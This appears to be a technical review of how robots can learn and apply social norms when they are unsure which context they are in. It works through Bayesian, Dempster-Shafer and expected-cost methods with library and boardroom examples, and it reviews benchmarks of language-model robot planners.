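The averaging update handles disagreement better but does little to correct for insincere answers. It can give unreliable speakers less weight, but if they are all equally unreliable, the average stays the same. A Bayesian model can account for both disagreement and insincerity. Suppose each patron gives an honest opinion with probability 0.3 and otherwise answers yes or no at random. If a share r of patrons really accept talking, the expected share of yeses is 0.3r + 0.35. When 60 of 100 patrons say yes, the best estimate of r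 is (0.6 − 0.35)/0.3, or 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.16. The random answers pull the observed share of yeses towards one half and make the estimate imprecise even with 100 patrons.

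## Learning norms while unsure of the context

The learners described so far knew which context each piece of evidence came from. In NormGym, too, Li and colleagues let the models see the whole environment and kept one norm in force throughout each episode. A robot that moves between rooms doesn't have these advantages. If it hears someone talking near a doorway, it can't learn much until it has some idea which room's norms the person is following. In their paper on the library and the boardroom, Sarathy and colleagues tested how this uncertainty affects the belief-interval algorithm.

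### Two agents at the boardroom door

Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom. Both observed the same sequence of evidence, which came from the yes-or-no answers in the detection experiment. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was certain at the beginning and the end but unsure around the threshold. While it was unsure, it used the evidence to update its norms for both rooms.

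Each agent learned permissions for six actions in each room. Two of the 12 combinations had no data, including drinking in the library. Half of the results are shown here:

| Permission | Endorsement rate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
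| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the library | 0.95 | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Agent 1's intervals contain all ten known endorsement rates, while Agent 2's contain only four. Agent 2's whole interval for talking in the library is above 0.5, although most people said talking there was not permitted.

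For the four actions with data from both rooms, Agent 2's intervals are about 0.22 wide and Agent 1's about 0.37. Agent 2, which was less sure of its context, therefore appears more certain about the norms. Sarathy and colleagues had expected an agent that was unsure of its context to be less certain about whether a norm applied, but also to have narrower intervals because it would use the threshold data for both rooms. These expectations conflict, and for these four actions the intervals did narrow. The paper presents the difference between the agents as a success, since agents that recognise contexts differently should end up with different beliefs. However, Agent 2's intervals are less accurate, and their narrow width does not show this.

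### Counting the same evidence twice

*Double counting* usually means combining opinions as if they rested on independent evidence when they don't. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes the problem in subjective logic, a formalism related to Dempster-Shafer theory. Agent 2 makes a similar mistake. It counts each answer only once per interval, but it uses an answer from the threshold as evidence about both the library and the boardroom, even though the answer describes only one of them.

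The interval widths show how much extra evidence this creates, though the following reconstruction is not from the paper. If p1 is constant, an interval's width after n definite answers is p1^n. Agent 1's width of 0.37 is close to e^−1 and Agent 2's width of 0.22 is close to e^−1.5, as if Agent 2 had 50% more data. If Agent 1 learned from 30 answers per room, Agent 2 learned from the equivalent of 45. The simplest explanation is that half of each room's answers came at the threshold and Agent 2 counted them at full weight for both rooms, so 60 answers counted as 90.

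This explanation reproduces all 24 published intervals to within 0.03. For talking in the library, Agent 2 would process 30 library answers followed by 15 from the boardroom. Because the update favours recent answers, the 30 have a total weight of e^−0.5 − e^−1.5 = 0.383 and the 15 have a total weight of 1 − e^−0.5 = 0.393. The interval is then

α = 0.42 × 0.383 + 1.00 × 0.393 = 0.554

β = 0.554 + e^−1.5 = 0.777

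which is close to the published [0.57, 0.78]. About half the weight behind this library norm comes from the boardroom, which supplied only a third of the answers. The boardroom norms are less distorted because the misplaced library answers came early and later answers reduced their influence. If the agent had walked in the other direction, the boardroom norms would have suffered more.

The last two rows of the table fit the same explanation. Agent 2's belief of 0.29 that drinking is permitted in the library comes entirely from the boardroom data. There was no boardroom data on computers, so the algorithm treated those answers as "unknown" and widened an interval that had been based on good library evidence.

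Sarathy and colleagues suggest that agents could find such differences by comparing their intervals, and could count as agreeing if the intervals overlap or their centres are close. The overlap test would miss the problem here because the two agents' intervals overlap for all 12 norms, even though the share of committed mass in favour of talking in the library is about 0.42 for Agent 1 and 0.72 for Agent 2. Comparing the centres for that norm, 0.46 and 0.68, would be more informative. Sarathy and colleagues also suggest that an agent could compare its intervals with human endorsement rates. Known rates for a few actions could reveal a poor context detector, but a robot that had rates for every action would not need to learn the norms.

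### Working out where an observation came from

An invented example shows how a robot could use the threshold data better. Suppose it has made 10 observations that clearly came from the library, and people accepted talking in four of them. In another 10 that clearly came from the boardroom, people always accepted it. The robot has also made 10 observations at the threshold, each equally likely to have come from either room, and people accepted talking in seven of them.

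If the robot counts the threshold observations in both rooms, as Agent 2 did, its estimate for the library is (4 + 7)/20 = 0.55. It could instead split each one evenly between the rooms, which gives (4 + 3.5)/15 = 0.50. Splitting them avoids counting any observation twice, but half of every boardroom observation at the threshold still counts towards the library's norm.

What a person does is also evidence of which room they are in. The clear observations suggest that 40% of people in the library accept talking and everyone in the boardroom does. By Bayes' rule:

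P(library | accepts talking) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.286

P(library | objects) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The seven acceptances therefore add 7 × 0.286 = 2 acceptances to the library's count, and the three objections all belong there. The new estimate is (4 + 2)/(10 + 5) = 0.40. The four options compare as follows:

| Use of the threshold data | Library estimate | Boardroom estimate | Total observations counted |
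|---|---|---|---|
| Count in both rooms | 0.55 | 0.85 | 40 |
| Split evenly | 0.50 | 0.90 | 30 |
| Bayesian mixture step | 0.40 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Leave out | 0.40 | 1.00 | 20 |

A mixture model describes data that come from several groups when it is unclear which group produced each item. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which is usually used to fit one, alternates between assigning the data to groups and re-estimating each group's rates until the estimates settle. In this example they settle after one step.

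Leaving out the threshold data gives the same estimates here because they are exactly what five typical people from each room would produce. Including them makes the estimates more precise. Assuming the boardroom's rate is known, they lower the standard error of the library estimate from 0.155 to 0.137, which is what about 13 clear observations would give. The 10 threshold observations therefore add only about as much precision to the library estimate as three clear ones would. The mixture step's count of 15 library observations overstates the evidence, because the robot does not know which five of the threshold observations belong to the library. The robot should not use that count to set the width of an interval.

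Using norms to identify the room and the room to learn the norms is somewhat circular. Tan and colleagues faced a similar problem with their robot that learned who owned what. Besides inferring owners from rules, it predicted them from features such as an object's position. They used the predictions as inputs to the inferences but not the reverse, because a model that trains on its own predictions becomes overconfident. The EM algorithm avoids one form of this error, counting guesses as evidence, by returning to the original observations at each step and replacing its old assignments rather than storing them as new observations.

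### What the mixture step assumes

The clear observations are needed to learn separate rates for the two rooms. If every observation came from the threshold and 70% of people accepted talking, rates of 0.4 and 1.0 would fit the data as well as 0.7 in both rooms. Observing several actions by the same person helps because the combination can indicate the room, though the 2017 algorithm can't use such combinations. If both rooms are equally likely beforehand, the endorsement rates from the detection experiment give someone who accepts talking a 70% chance of being in the boardroom. If the same person also objects to walking about, the chance rises to 95%, assuming the two judgements are independent within each room.

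The estimate also depends on assuming that each room is equally likely at the threshold. If the robot assumed an 80% chance of the library, one mixture step would give a library rate of 0.48, and with a 20% chance it would give 0.34. The boardroom rate of exactly 1.0 is another strong assumption, since it implies that anyone who objects must be in the library. Starting from a flat distribution over both rates would lower the boardroom rate to 0.875 and give a library rate of 0.43.

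There may be more contexts than the two rooms. People often stop in doorways to say goodbye or take a phone call, and the norms there may differ from those in either room. A mixture of two contexts would have to assign these observations to the library or the boardroom. Ayub and Wagner allowed for new contexts in a simple way, by letting Pepper report an unknown type of place.

Finally, the calculation ignores the order of the observations. Suppose the robot crosses the threshold exactly once and the three objections are the first, third and fifth of the ten observations there. If nobody in the boardroom ever objects, the first five observations must all come from the library. If the robot was also equally likely to cross at any point, the sixth observation, an acceptance, has about a 40% chance of coming from the library, and the tenth less than 1%. The basic mixture step gives every acceptance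 the same 29%. Using the order changes the estimated objection rate in the library only from 0.40 to 0.42, but the robot can judge much better which room each observation came from. A hidden Markov model, in which a hidden context changes step by step, can make such calculations for longer routes.

### Updating several memories at once

People seem to learn movements in a similar way. In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021), participants reached for targets while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hand left or right. During training, each of two target locations was paired with a push in one direction, so participants formed a separate memory for each combination. The experimenters then sometimes paired a location with the other push and measured how much a single trial changed one of the memories.

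The memory changed most when both the location and the push matched its context, least when neither did, and by an amount in between when the two conflicted. This pattern appeared only after training, and it supports a model that updates every memory in proportion to the probability that its context is the current one. The model also reserves some probability for a context it has never met and can create a new memory for it, which would help a robot that encounters doorway norms.

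This evidence is about movements, not social norms. *Structuring the World*, a review by Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026), notes that nobody yet knows how the brain carries out this kind of inference, and that updating several memories at once seems to conflict with the standard view in neuroscience that only one memory changes at a time.

The same principle would be easy to add to the 2017 norm-learning algorithm. The robot could multiply p2, the weight of new evidence, by the probability that the observation came from that norm's context. In the example, an acceptance at the threshold would have 29% of the normal weight for the library and 71% for the boardroom, which add up to the weight of one clear observation. The data format's measure of how reliably a source detects context would not help, because it is part of the source's mass and so cancels out. The correction has to depend on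 both what the person did and where the robot was.

### Mass on "library or boardroom"

Dempster-Shafer theory offers another way to label the threshold data. A clear library observation has all its mass on {library}, while an observation at the threshold can have all its mass on {library, boardroom}. *Learning from partially supervised data using mixture models and belief functions* adapts the EM algorithm to such labels. Denœux, in *Maximum likelihood estimation from Uncertain Data in the Belief Function Framework*, extends the method to uncertain observations as well as uncertain labels.

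Denœux's algorithm assigns an observation by multiplying three numbers for each context: the context's estimated share of all the data, the plausibility that the observation belongs to it, and the probability of such an observation there. It then rescales the products to sum to 1. When all the mass is on {library, boardroom}, both contexts have a plausibility of 1, so the label doesn't help distinguish them. The library estimate in the example is again 0.40. If the camera instead supported a mass of 0.4 on {library} and 0.6 on {library, boardroom}, the boardroom's plausibility would fall to 0.6, and the probability that someone who accepted talking was in the library would rise from 29% to 40%.

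The results depend only on the plausibility of each single context, and Denœux points out that they would be the same if the plausibilities were rescaled into probabilities. With this method, the robot therefore learns the same thing whether it has no idea which room an observation came from or thinks both rooms are equally likely. The set-valued label is only a convenient way to record ignorance.

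The algorithm also estimates each context's share from all the data. This works well in the example because each room accounts for 15 of the 30 observations. But a robot that had spent most of its day in the library would assume that most of the threshold observations came from there too. Estimating a separate share for the threshold would be better.

Denœux tested the method on simulated data in which some class labels had been replaced at random. Labels that included a measure of their uncertainty gave better results than noisy labels treated as certain. They never gave worse results than using no labels, even when almost all the labels were unreliable. However, Denœux calculated the plausibilities from the true error probabilities. A robot that overestimates how well it recognises rooms could do worse than it would with no labels.

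Denœux's independence assumptions also do not account for the robot's route. In *Partially-Hidden Markov Models*, Ramasso, Denœux and Zerhouni address this by training a hidden Markov model with a belief-function label at each time step.

These methods produce a single estimate for each norm. To keep an interval, the robot could calculate the lowest and highest library rates that any assignment of the threshold data would allow. The lowest is 4/13 (0.31), if only the three objections came from the library, and the highest is 11/17 (0.65), if only the seven acceptances did. Unlike Agent 2's intervals, [0.31, 0.65] reflects the robot's uncertainty about its context. But the interval widens and becomes less useful as threshold data accumulate. With 100 threshold observations, 70 of them acceptances, it would be [0.10, 0.93], and the robot would do better to ignore those observations.

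Most of this is unnecessary if the robot can ask someone what type of place it is in. Confirming this took Pepper about five seconds at each location. Without that check, its two wrong guesses could have put up to six answers under the wrong type of place. Asking about the place also helps the robot classify everything it observes there, whereas asking about a norm gives it information about only one action.

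## Working out which norms apply in an uncertain context

A robot that has learned a set of norms for each context still has to work out which norms apply where it is. It usually starts with a scene recogniser, a program that takes camera images and scores each context on its list, with the scores summing to 1. In Pepper's recogniser, Ayub and Wagner used a neural network trained on photographs of places to turn each image into a list of features, and a small second network to score the types of place Pepper had encountered so far. Pepper then passed on only the label with the highest score.

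The scores look like probabilities, but they are often too extreme. They also leave no room for an unknown context, because the known ones share the whole total between them. A recogniser that has only learned libraries and boardrooms must label a chapel as one or the other, and may give its choice a score of 0.97. This is why Pepper needed its separate check for unknown types of place. (Ayub and Wagner's paper prints the condition for that check the wrong way round, so that familiar places would count as unknown.)

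### Calibrating the scores

A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the images it labels with a score of 0.9 have the correct label. An overconfident recogniser might be right about only 70% of them. Engineers can correct this with labelled images that the recogniser has not trained on. In temperature scaling, for example, they divide the logarithm of the odds by the constant that makes the scores fit these images best. A score of 0.95 for the library against 0.05 for the boardroom means odds of 19 to 1. With a constant of 2, the odds fall to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, and the library's score becomes 0.81.

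*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into a robot's movements. The models' confidence did not match how often they succeeded. Two corrections that need little computation improved the match: averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and fitting a curve from raw confidence to actual success for each part of the movement. Similar corrections should work for scene labels, although the study measured only success at tasks.

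Calibration is a property of averages, so it does not guarantee a useful score for any particular room. In a building where 60% of the rooms are libraries, a recogniser that gives every room a score of 0.6 for "library" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help the robot distinguish libraries from other rooms.

Vision-language models, which can also label scenes, have a related weakness. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a way to train them to give separate confidence scores for what they saw and how they reasoned. A manual review of 1,000 answers found that the confident mistakes came mostly from details that the model had misperceived or that were not in the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether the scores change when experimenters alter parts of the text a model wrote before giving them. The visual confidence score hardly moved in 64% to 73% of cases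 without VL-Calibration training, and in 70% to 79% with it. A model might give much the same score whether its analysis described bookshelves or a long table and a projector.

The scores also reflect how often each context appeared in the training data. Suppose a recogniser trained on four library photographs for every boardroom photograph scores the doorway 0.6 for library and 0.4 for boardroom. These are odds of 1.5 to 1 for the library, but the training proportions alone would give 4 to 1, so the image favours the boardroom by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7. The robot therefore has to divide the scores by the training proportions before combining them with its own prior.

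### Sets of contexts and contexts inside contexts

A recogniser can also return a set of contexts instead of a single label. Conformal prediction is a standard method for choosing the set. The robot might take 99 labelled images and record the score that the recogniser gave each image's true context. To get sets that contain the true context at least 90% of the time, it uses the tenth-lowest of these scores as a threshold and includes every context that reaches it. With a threshold of 0.15 and scores of 0.60 for the library, 0.35 for the boardroom and 0.05 for a café, the set is {library, boardroom}. The 90% is an average over places similar to those in the labelled images. It may not hold in a very different building, and the set can never include a context missing from the recogniser's list.

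Dempster-Shafer theory allows the robot to put mass on both single contexts and sets of contexts. Suppose the scores are 0.64 for the library and 0.36 for the boardroom, but the robot trusts its recogniser only 70% in poor light. The robot can discount the scores by multiplying both by 0.7 and putting the remainder on the whole frame. This gives masses of 0.45 on {library}, 0.25 on {boardroom} and 0.30 on {library, boardroom}.

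One context can also contain another. Most people would accept a quiet conversation at a library's checkout desk, even if they objected to one between the shelves. "Library" and "checkout desk" are both correct labels for a robot at the desk. If the labels' scores must sum to 1, an even split could mean either that the robot is certain it is at a desk in a library or that it can't tell whether it is at the desk. Using contexts that exclude each other, such as "library, at the desk", "library, elsewhere" and "boardroom", removes this ambiguity. If the robot then sees bookshelves, Dempster-Shafer theory lets it assign mass to the two library contexts as a set, without dividing it between them. A Bayesian robot would divide the probability according to how much time it expects to spend at the desk.

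Narrower contexts leave less data for each norm, as Wen and colleagues found with waiters and friends. Their results also show that several norms may fit the same situation. For "Will you get me some noodles?", the interval for the meaning "the speaker wants the hearer to get them some noodles" was [0.88, 0.96] across all situations and [0.73, 0.97] when the hearer was not a waiter. Both the general norm and the narrower one apply to a guest at a friend's house. The robot should not combine them with Dempster's rule, because the answers used to estimate the narrower norm were also used to estimate the general one.

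A Bayesian robot can use the norm for a broad context as a prior for a narrower one. Suppose it gives the library's endorsement rate for talking, 0.42, the same weight as five answers. If two people at the desk both accept talking, its estimate for the desk is (5 × 0.42 + 2)/(5 + 2), or 0.59. If ten out of ten people accept it, the estimate rises to 0.81 and depends mostly on the desk's data.

Some parts of a context are not visible in the room. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether language models can use norms to work out which object a person means. When someone who is cooking asks a robot for "the spatula", the norm that people cook with clean tools implies that they mean the clean one. During a cleaning task in the same room, dirty objects would be relevant instead. A recogniser that only labels the room as a kitchen would therefore not provide enough information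 to choose the object. Human participants agreed fairly well about cleanliness in cooking but less about norms about hazards and ownership.

### Averaging over contexts with probabilities

Once the robot has a probability for each context, the Bayesian step is a weighted average:

P(permitted) = sum over contexts of P(context) × endorsement rate in that context

For talking, with a probability of 0.6 for the library and 0.4 for the boardroom, the products are:

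| Context | Probability | Endorsement rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.252 |
| Boardroom | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.652 |

The endorsement rate here is the probability that a person present would not object, so the result means there is a 0.652 probability that a randomly chosen person in the room would accept talking. To find instead the probability that the room has no rule against talking, the robot would replace each endorsement rate with the posterior probability that talking is permitted in that room.

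If several people are present, the robot has to calculate the chance that nobody objects in each context before combining the results. Suppose there are five people, who react independently once the room is known. In the library, the chance that none of them objects is 0.42⁵, or 0.013, while in the boardroom it is 1. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.013 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.41. Raising the single-person chance, 0.652, to the fifth power would give only 0.12, because it would treat the five people as if each might be in a different room.

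The same applies to combinations of actions. Walking about has endorsement rates of 0.91 in the library and 0.32 in the boardroom, so its average is 0.674. If the two judgements are independent within each room, the chance that a person accepts both talking and walking is 0.6 × 0.42 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.32, or 0.36. Multiplying the two averages would give 0.44, which is too high because people endorse walking more in the library and talking more in the boardroom.

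Poor calibration distorts the result. The average for talking is 0.45 with the overconfident library score of 0.95, and 0.53 with the corrected score of 0.81. The robot can also include an unknown context if it can estimate the endorsement rate there. In the detection experiment, people accepted 66% of the actions imported from other scenes, which is a reasonable starting guess. With probabilities of 0.50 for the library, 0.35 for the boardroom and 0.15 for somewhere else, the average for talking is 0.21 + 0.35 + 0.10, or 0.66.

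### Averaging over contexts with belief intervals

The Dempster-Shafer version uses the three masses from the discounted recogniser. The norm intervals are those of the simulated agent that always knew its room: [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library and [0.62, 1.0] for talking in the boardroom. If the robot might be in either room, the chance that talking is acceptable is at least the lower of the two beliefs, 0.27, and at most the higher of the two plausibilities, 1.0. The robot multiplies each mass by both ends of the corresponding interval and adds up the products:

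| Context | Mass | Norm interval | Product for belief | Product for plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {library} | 0.45 | [0.27, 0.64] | 0.1215 | 0.2880 |
| {boardroom} | 0.25 | [0.62, 1.0] | 0.1550 | 0.2500 |
| {library, boardroom} | 0.30 | [0.27, 1.0] | 0.0810 | 0.3000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3575 | 0.8380 |

The belief interval for "talking is permitted here" is therefore about [0.36, 0.84].

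This calculation treats the intervals as bounds on a probability. If they instead describe what the evidence supports, the mass on {library, boardroom} counts in favour of talking only when the evidence from both rooms supports talking. If those two bodies of evidence are independent, the weight is 0.27 × 0.62, or 0.17, instead of 0.27. The belief falls to 0.33, and the plausibility stays at 0.84.

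The two methods agree more closely than it appears from the results. Dividing the mass of 0.30 equally between the rooms gives the probabilities in the Bayesian example, 0.6 and 0.4. If the robot had enough answers to know both endorsement rates exactly, its interval would be [0.565, 0.739], centred on 0.652.

The original interval is 0.48 wide. Learning the endorsement rates exactly would reduce the width to 0.17, while identifying the room would reduce it only to 0.37 or 0.38, the width of a single room's norm interval. In this example, the robot's ignorance of the norms therefore adds more uncertainty than its doubt about the room. If the mass of 0.30 also covered contexts missing from the list, its norm interval would have to be [0, 1], and the total interval would become [0.28, 0.84].

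### Rules with uncertain premises in a robot architecture

Scheutz's group had already built uncertain contexts into a robot's reasoning before the norm-learning papers. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, describe a kitchen robot running on DIARC, the group's software for perception, language, planning and action. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018), in *A Logic-Based Computational Framework for Inferring Cognitive Affordances*, set out the method in full. Its rules have the form

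f ∧ c ⇒ [α, β] a

where f is a feature that the robot perceives, c is a context and a is something that an object allows the robot to do. This includes social limits on what it may do. For example, one rule covers grasping a knife by the blade when handing it to someone, so that the handle points towards the other person.

The robot represents its place and its task separately, which suits contexts that overlap. When someone asks for something to cut a tomato with, it might assign a mass of 1.0 to being in a kitchen, 0.95 to a task of giving and 0.05 to a task of using. It retrieves the rules whose contexts have enough mass and looks for the features that those rules mention. Then it combines the feature and the context into a single premise by multiplying their beliefs and, separately, their plausibilities. If the premise has the interval [αₚ, βₚ] and the rule has [αᵣ, βᵣ], the conclusion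 gets:

Bel(a) = αₚ × αᵣ

Pl(a) = 1 − (1 − βₚ) × (1 − βᵣ)

Suppose the robot sees a knife and is fairly sure that it has a sharp edge, with an interval of [0.95, 1]. The robot is certain that it is in a kitchen, and the rule that sharp objects in kitchens can cut has the interval [0.8, 1]. The belief that the knife can cut is 0.95 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the plausibility is 1.

The formula for belief makes sense, because a rule should count for less when its premise is doubtful. The formula for plausibility works badly for norms that have evidence against them. For example, if the robot is certain that it is in the library, its interval for talking should be the library's, [0.27, 0.64], but the formula gives [0.27, 1], which discards all the evidence against talking. If the robot is certain that it is not in the library, the formula gives [0, 0.64], which counts the library's evidence against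 talking in a place where the library's norms do not apply. The knife example does not reveal this problem because both plausibilities are 1.

The formula Pl(a) = 1 − αₚ × (1 − βᵣ) avoids both errors. It weights evidence against the conclusion by how strongly the robot believes the premise. The resulting interval is [0.27, 0.64] in the library and [0, 1] outside it.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, Sarathy and Scheutz combine the results with Yager's rule, which moves conflicting mass to the whole frame. For the doorway, their method gives an interval of [0.24, 0.92] for talking, compared with [0.36, 0.84] in the table above. Correcting the plausibility formula narrows it only to [0.23, 0.86]. Most of the remaining difference arises because the method handles the library and boardroom rules separately, so it doesn't use the fact that the robot must be in one of the two rooms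 and that talking has some support in both.

Sarathy and Scheutz also applied the method to handing over objects in four settings: a care home, a garage, a line of people passing buckets to a fire and a pavement where someone is giving out flyers. They gave the same rules different intervals in each setting. If a mechanic reached out and asked for a wrench without looking up, the robot concluded that it could hand the wrench over. When a patient in the care home asked for a glass of water in the same way, the robot did not have enough support for that conclusion. Half of the 32 simulated situations included uncertain social cues, which made the conclusions less certain but did not change the overall pattern. The robot always knew which setting it was in, however, so the experiment did not test the method with an uncertain context.

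### What a single label leaves out

If Pepper's software had been running in the doorway, the recogniser would have output only the label "library", and the robot would have used an endorsement rate of 0.42 instead of 0.652. A small change in the scores would have switched the label to "boardroom" and the rate to 1.0. The robot also couldn't use new evidence to update its probabilities, because the label doesn't include them. If it next heard a sound four times as likely in a boardroom as in a library, its probability for the boardroom should rise from 0.4 to 0.73, but it couldn't calculate this from the label alone.

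DIARC passes on masses, which is much better, but its threshold for retrieving rules can cause a similar loss. Sarathy and Scheutz do not set a value for this threshold. In the doorway, a threshold of 0.5 would retrieve no rules for either room, 0.3 would retrieve only the library's, and 0.2 would retrieve both rooms' rules. Because the robot looks only for features that appear in its retrieved rules, dropping the boardroom rules could also stop it from noticing signs of a meeting.

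The 2016 paper includes another check, which compares a planned action with remembered situations. In its example, a robot carrying a knife is about to walk up to a person. It finds three similar situations: someone attacking another person from behind with a baseball bat (a similarity of 0.4465), someone surprising another person with flowers (0.4285) and someone with a hot saucepan warning others while passing behind them (0.2910). The closest match is morally unacceptable, so the robot changes its plan to alert the person first. The hot saucepan situation then becomes the closest match, and the revised plan passes the check.

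This outcome is sensible, but it depends on a tiny difference in similarity scores because the robot checks only whether the closest match is acceptable. If the similarity to the flowers had been 0.02 higher, the robot would have approached with the knife without a warning. Weighing all three situations would be safer, though the similarity scores are not probabilities and would need calibration first.

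### Whether robot planners use the right norms

Many newer systems have no explicit norm sets. Instead, a language model that can process images plans the robot's actions from a view of the scene and a goal. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planners follow unstated norms. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach an everyday goal by either following or breaking a norm. For instance, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or somewhere else. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors.

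Each scene came with no cue, with a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", or with the specific norm. Without a cue, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. The general reminder raised compliance to 43.9% and the specific norm raised it to 63.8%. The effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | No cue | General reminder | Specific norm |
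|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Avoiding private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Giving priority to an elder | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Turning off taps | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |

The high scores for giving way are partly due to the scoring method. The goal was to take a toy bear while another person was in the way. The specific cue told the robot to communicate politely, and a robot that spoke to the person got credit for both reaching the goal and following the norm, even if it never took the bear. For queues and taps, stating the specific norm worked slightly worse than the general reminder.

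The general reminder adds no information about the scene, so planners fail partly because they do not consider norms unless prompted. As the cues became more specific, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. Retrieving five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%, while a written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that noticing the relevant evidence is harder for planners than knowing the norms. The comparison somewhat overstates this, because a few descriptions contained hints, such as the one for private rooms, which included an instruction to consider whether to enter. Also, nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant.

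Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to look at the scene and suggest a norm. This is a more realistic test because a robot could run the model without human help. The model identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its suggestions raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. If right suggestions had worked as well as the specific cue (70.4% compliance for this planner) and wrong ones had made no difference, compliance would have been 0.673 × 70.4% + 0.327 × 21.6%, or 54.4%. The small shortfall suggests that wrong suggestions lowered compliance or that right ones were less clear than those written by people.

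LUDIUS supplies the household's rules, so it tests a later step than working out which norms apply. Kim and colleagues also gave the models the name of the current room and the identity of each speaker, which left little context to work out. In the edition on family customs, the best open-weight models still did worse than the leading commercial ones. Kimi K3 passed 72% of the episodes, Qwen3.8-27B 62% and Gemma 4 31B 49%.

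In the test with reversed customs, models that had followed a custom almost always followed its opposite too. This is the most relevant result for a robot that is unsure of its context. A planner that follows stated norms this consistently could make good use of a separate component that works out which norms apply, but it would probably also follow the wrong norms if that component chose the wrong room.

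## Acting on the most likely context or on expected cost

A robot that has probabilities for its context, and for the norms in each context, can use them to choose an action in two main ways. Both start from the cost of taking an action a in a context c:

L(a, c) = sum of P(n | c) × v(n) over all norms n that a would break

Here P(n | c) is the probability that norm n holds in context c, and v(n) is its violation cost. If c* is the most probable context, the two rules are:

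- Most-likely-context rule: choose the action with the lowest L(a, c*).
- Expected-cost rule: choose the action with the lowest sum of P(c) × L(a, c) over all contexts.

The robot in the doorway has a message to deliver aloud. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the room being the library and 0.4 to its being the boardroom. Suppose an objection costs 2 and an undelivered message costs 1 in either room. 58% of people would object to talking in the library, and nobody would object in the boardroom.

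| Action | Cost in the library | Cost in the boardroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stay silent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the most-likely-context rule, the robot assumes that it is in the library, where speaking has an expected cost of 1.16 and silence a cost of 1, so it stays silent. Under the expected-cost rule, it speaks, because the expected cost of speaking across the contexts is only 0.70. (The average endorsement rate of 0.652 gives the same figure, since 0.348 × 2 is about 0.70.) Speaking is slightly worse than silence in the library but much better in the boardroom, so it lowers the average cost by 0.30 if the probabilities are right.

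The two rules give different results only when an objection is between about 1.7 and 2.9 times as bad as an undelivered message. Under both rules, the robot speaks if an objection is less bad than this and stays silent if it is worse.

The expected-cost rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. With these costs, the robot speaks as long as the probability of the library is below 0.86. The overconfident recogniser described earlier gave the library 0.95, which would keep the robot silent, while the corrected score of 0.81 would let it speak. Temperature scaling never changes which context is most likely, so it would not affect a robot that follows the most-likely-context rule.

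Weighting by cost can also make a robot more cautious. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to being in an empty hospital corridor and 10% to being in a ward, where speaking would wake the patients. Waking them has a cost of 20. The robot speaks if it acts on the most likely context. It stays silent if it minimizes expected cost, because the expected cost of speaking is 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 1 for silence. It would speak under this rule only if the probability of the ward were below 5%.

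### When a compromise wins

The robot may have more than two options. Suppose it can also whisper, with these new costs:

| Action | Boardroom | Library | Average, library 0.6 | Average, boardroom 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 0 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Whisper | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Stay silent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Whispering is not the best action in either room, so a robot that acts only on the most likely context will never whisper, whatever probabilities it assigns to the rooms. But whispering has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of the boardroom is between 0.33 and 0.79.

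### When the rules agree

The rules must agree if one action is best in every context the robot might be in. They also agree if the most likely context is probable enough. With two contexts and two actions, let m be what the better action in the most likely context saves there, and M what it loses in the other context. The rules agree if

P(c*) > M / (M + m)

In the first doorway example, silence lowers the cost by 0.16 in the library and raises it by 1 in the boardroom, so silence has the lower expected cost only if the probability of the library is above 1/1.16, or about 0.86. In the hospital, speaking lowers the cost by 1 in the corridor and raises it by 19 in the ward, so the probability of the corridor must be above 19/20, or 0.95, for speaking to have the lower expected cost.

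In a third case, each context has its own right action and all mistakes are equally bad. The expected cost of an action is then proportional to the probability that it is wrong, so the best choice is the right action for the most likely context. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) gives an example from robot manipulation, where a part may click into place at either of two positions. The robot aims for the position most likely to be right, because a point halfway between the two is certainly wrong.

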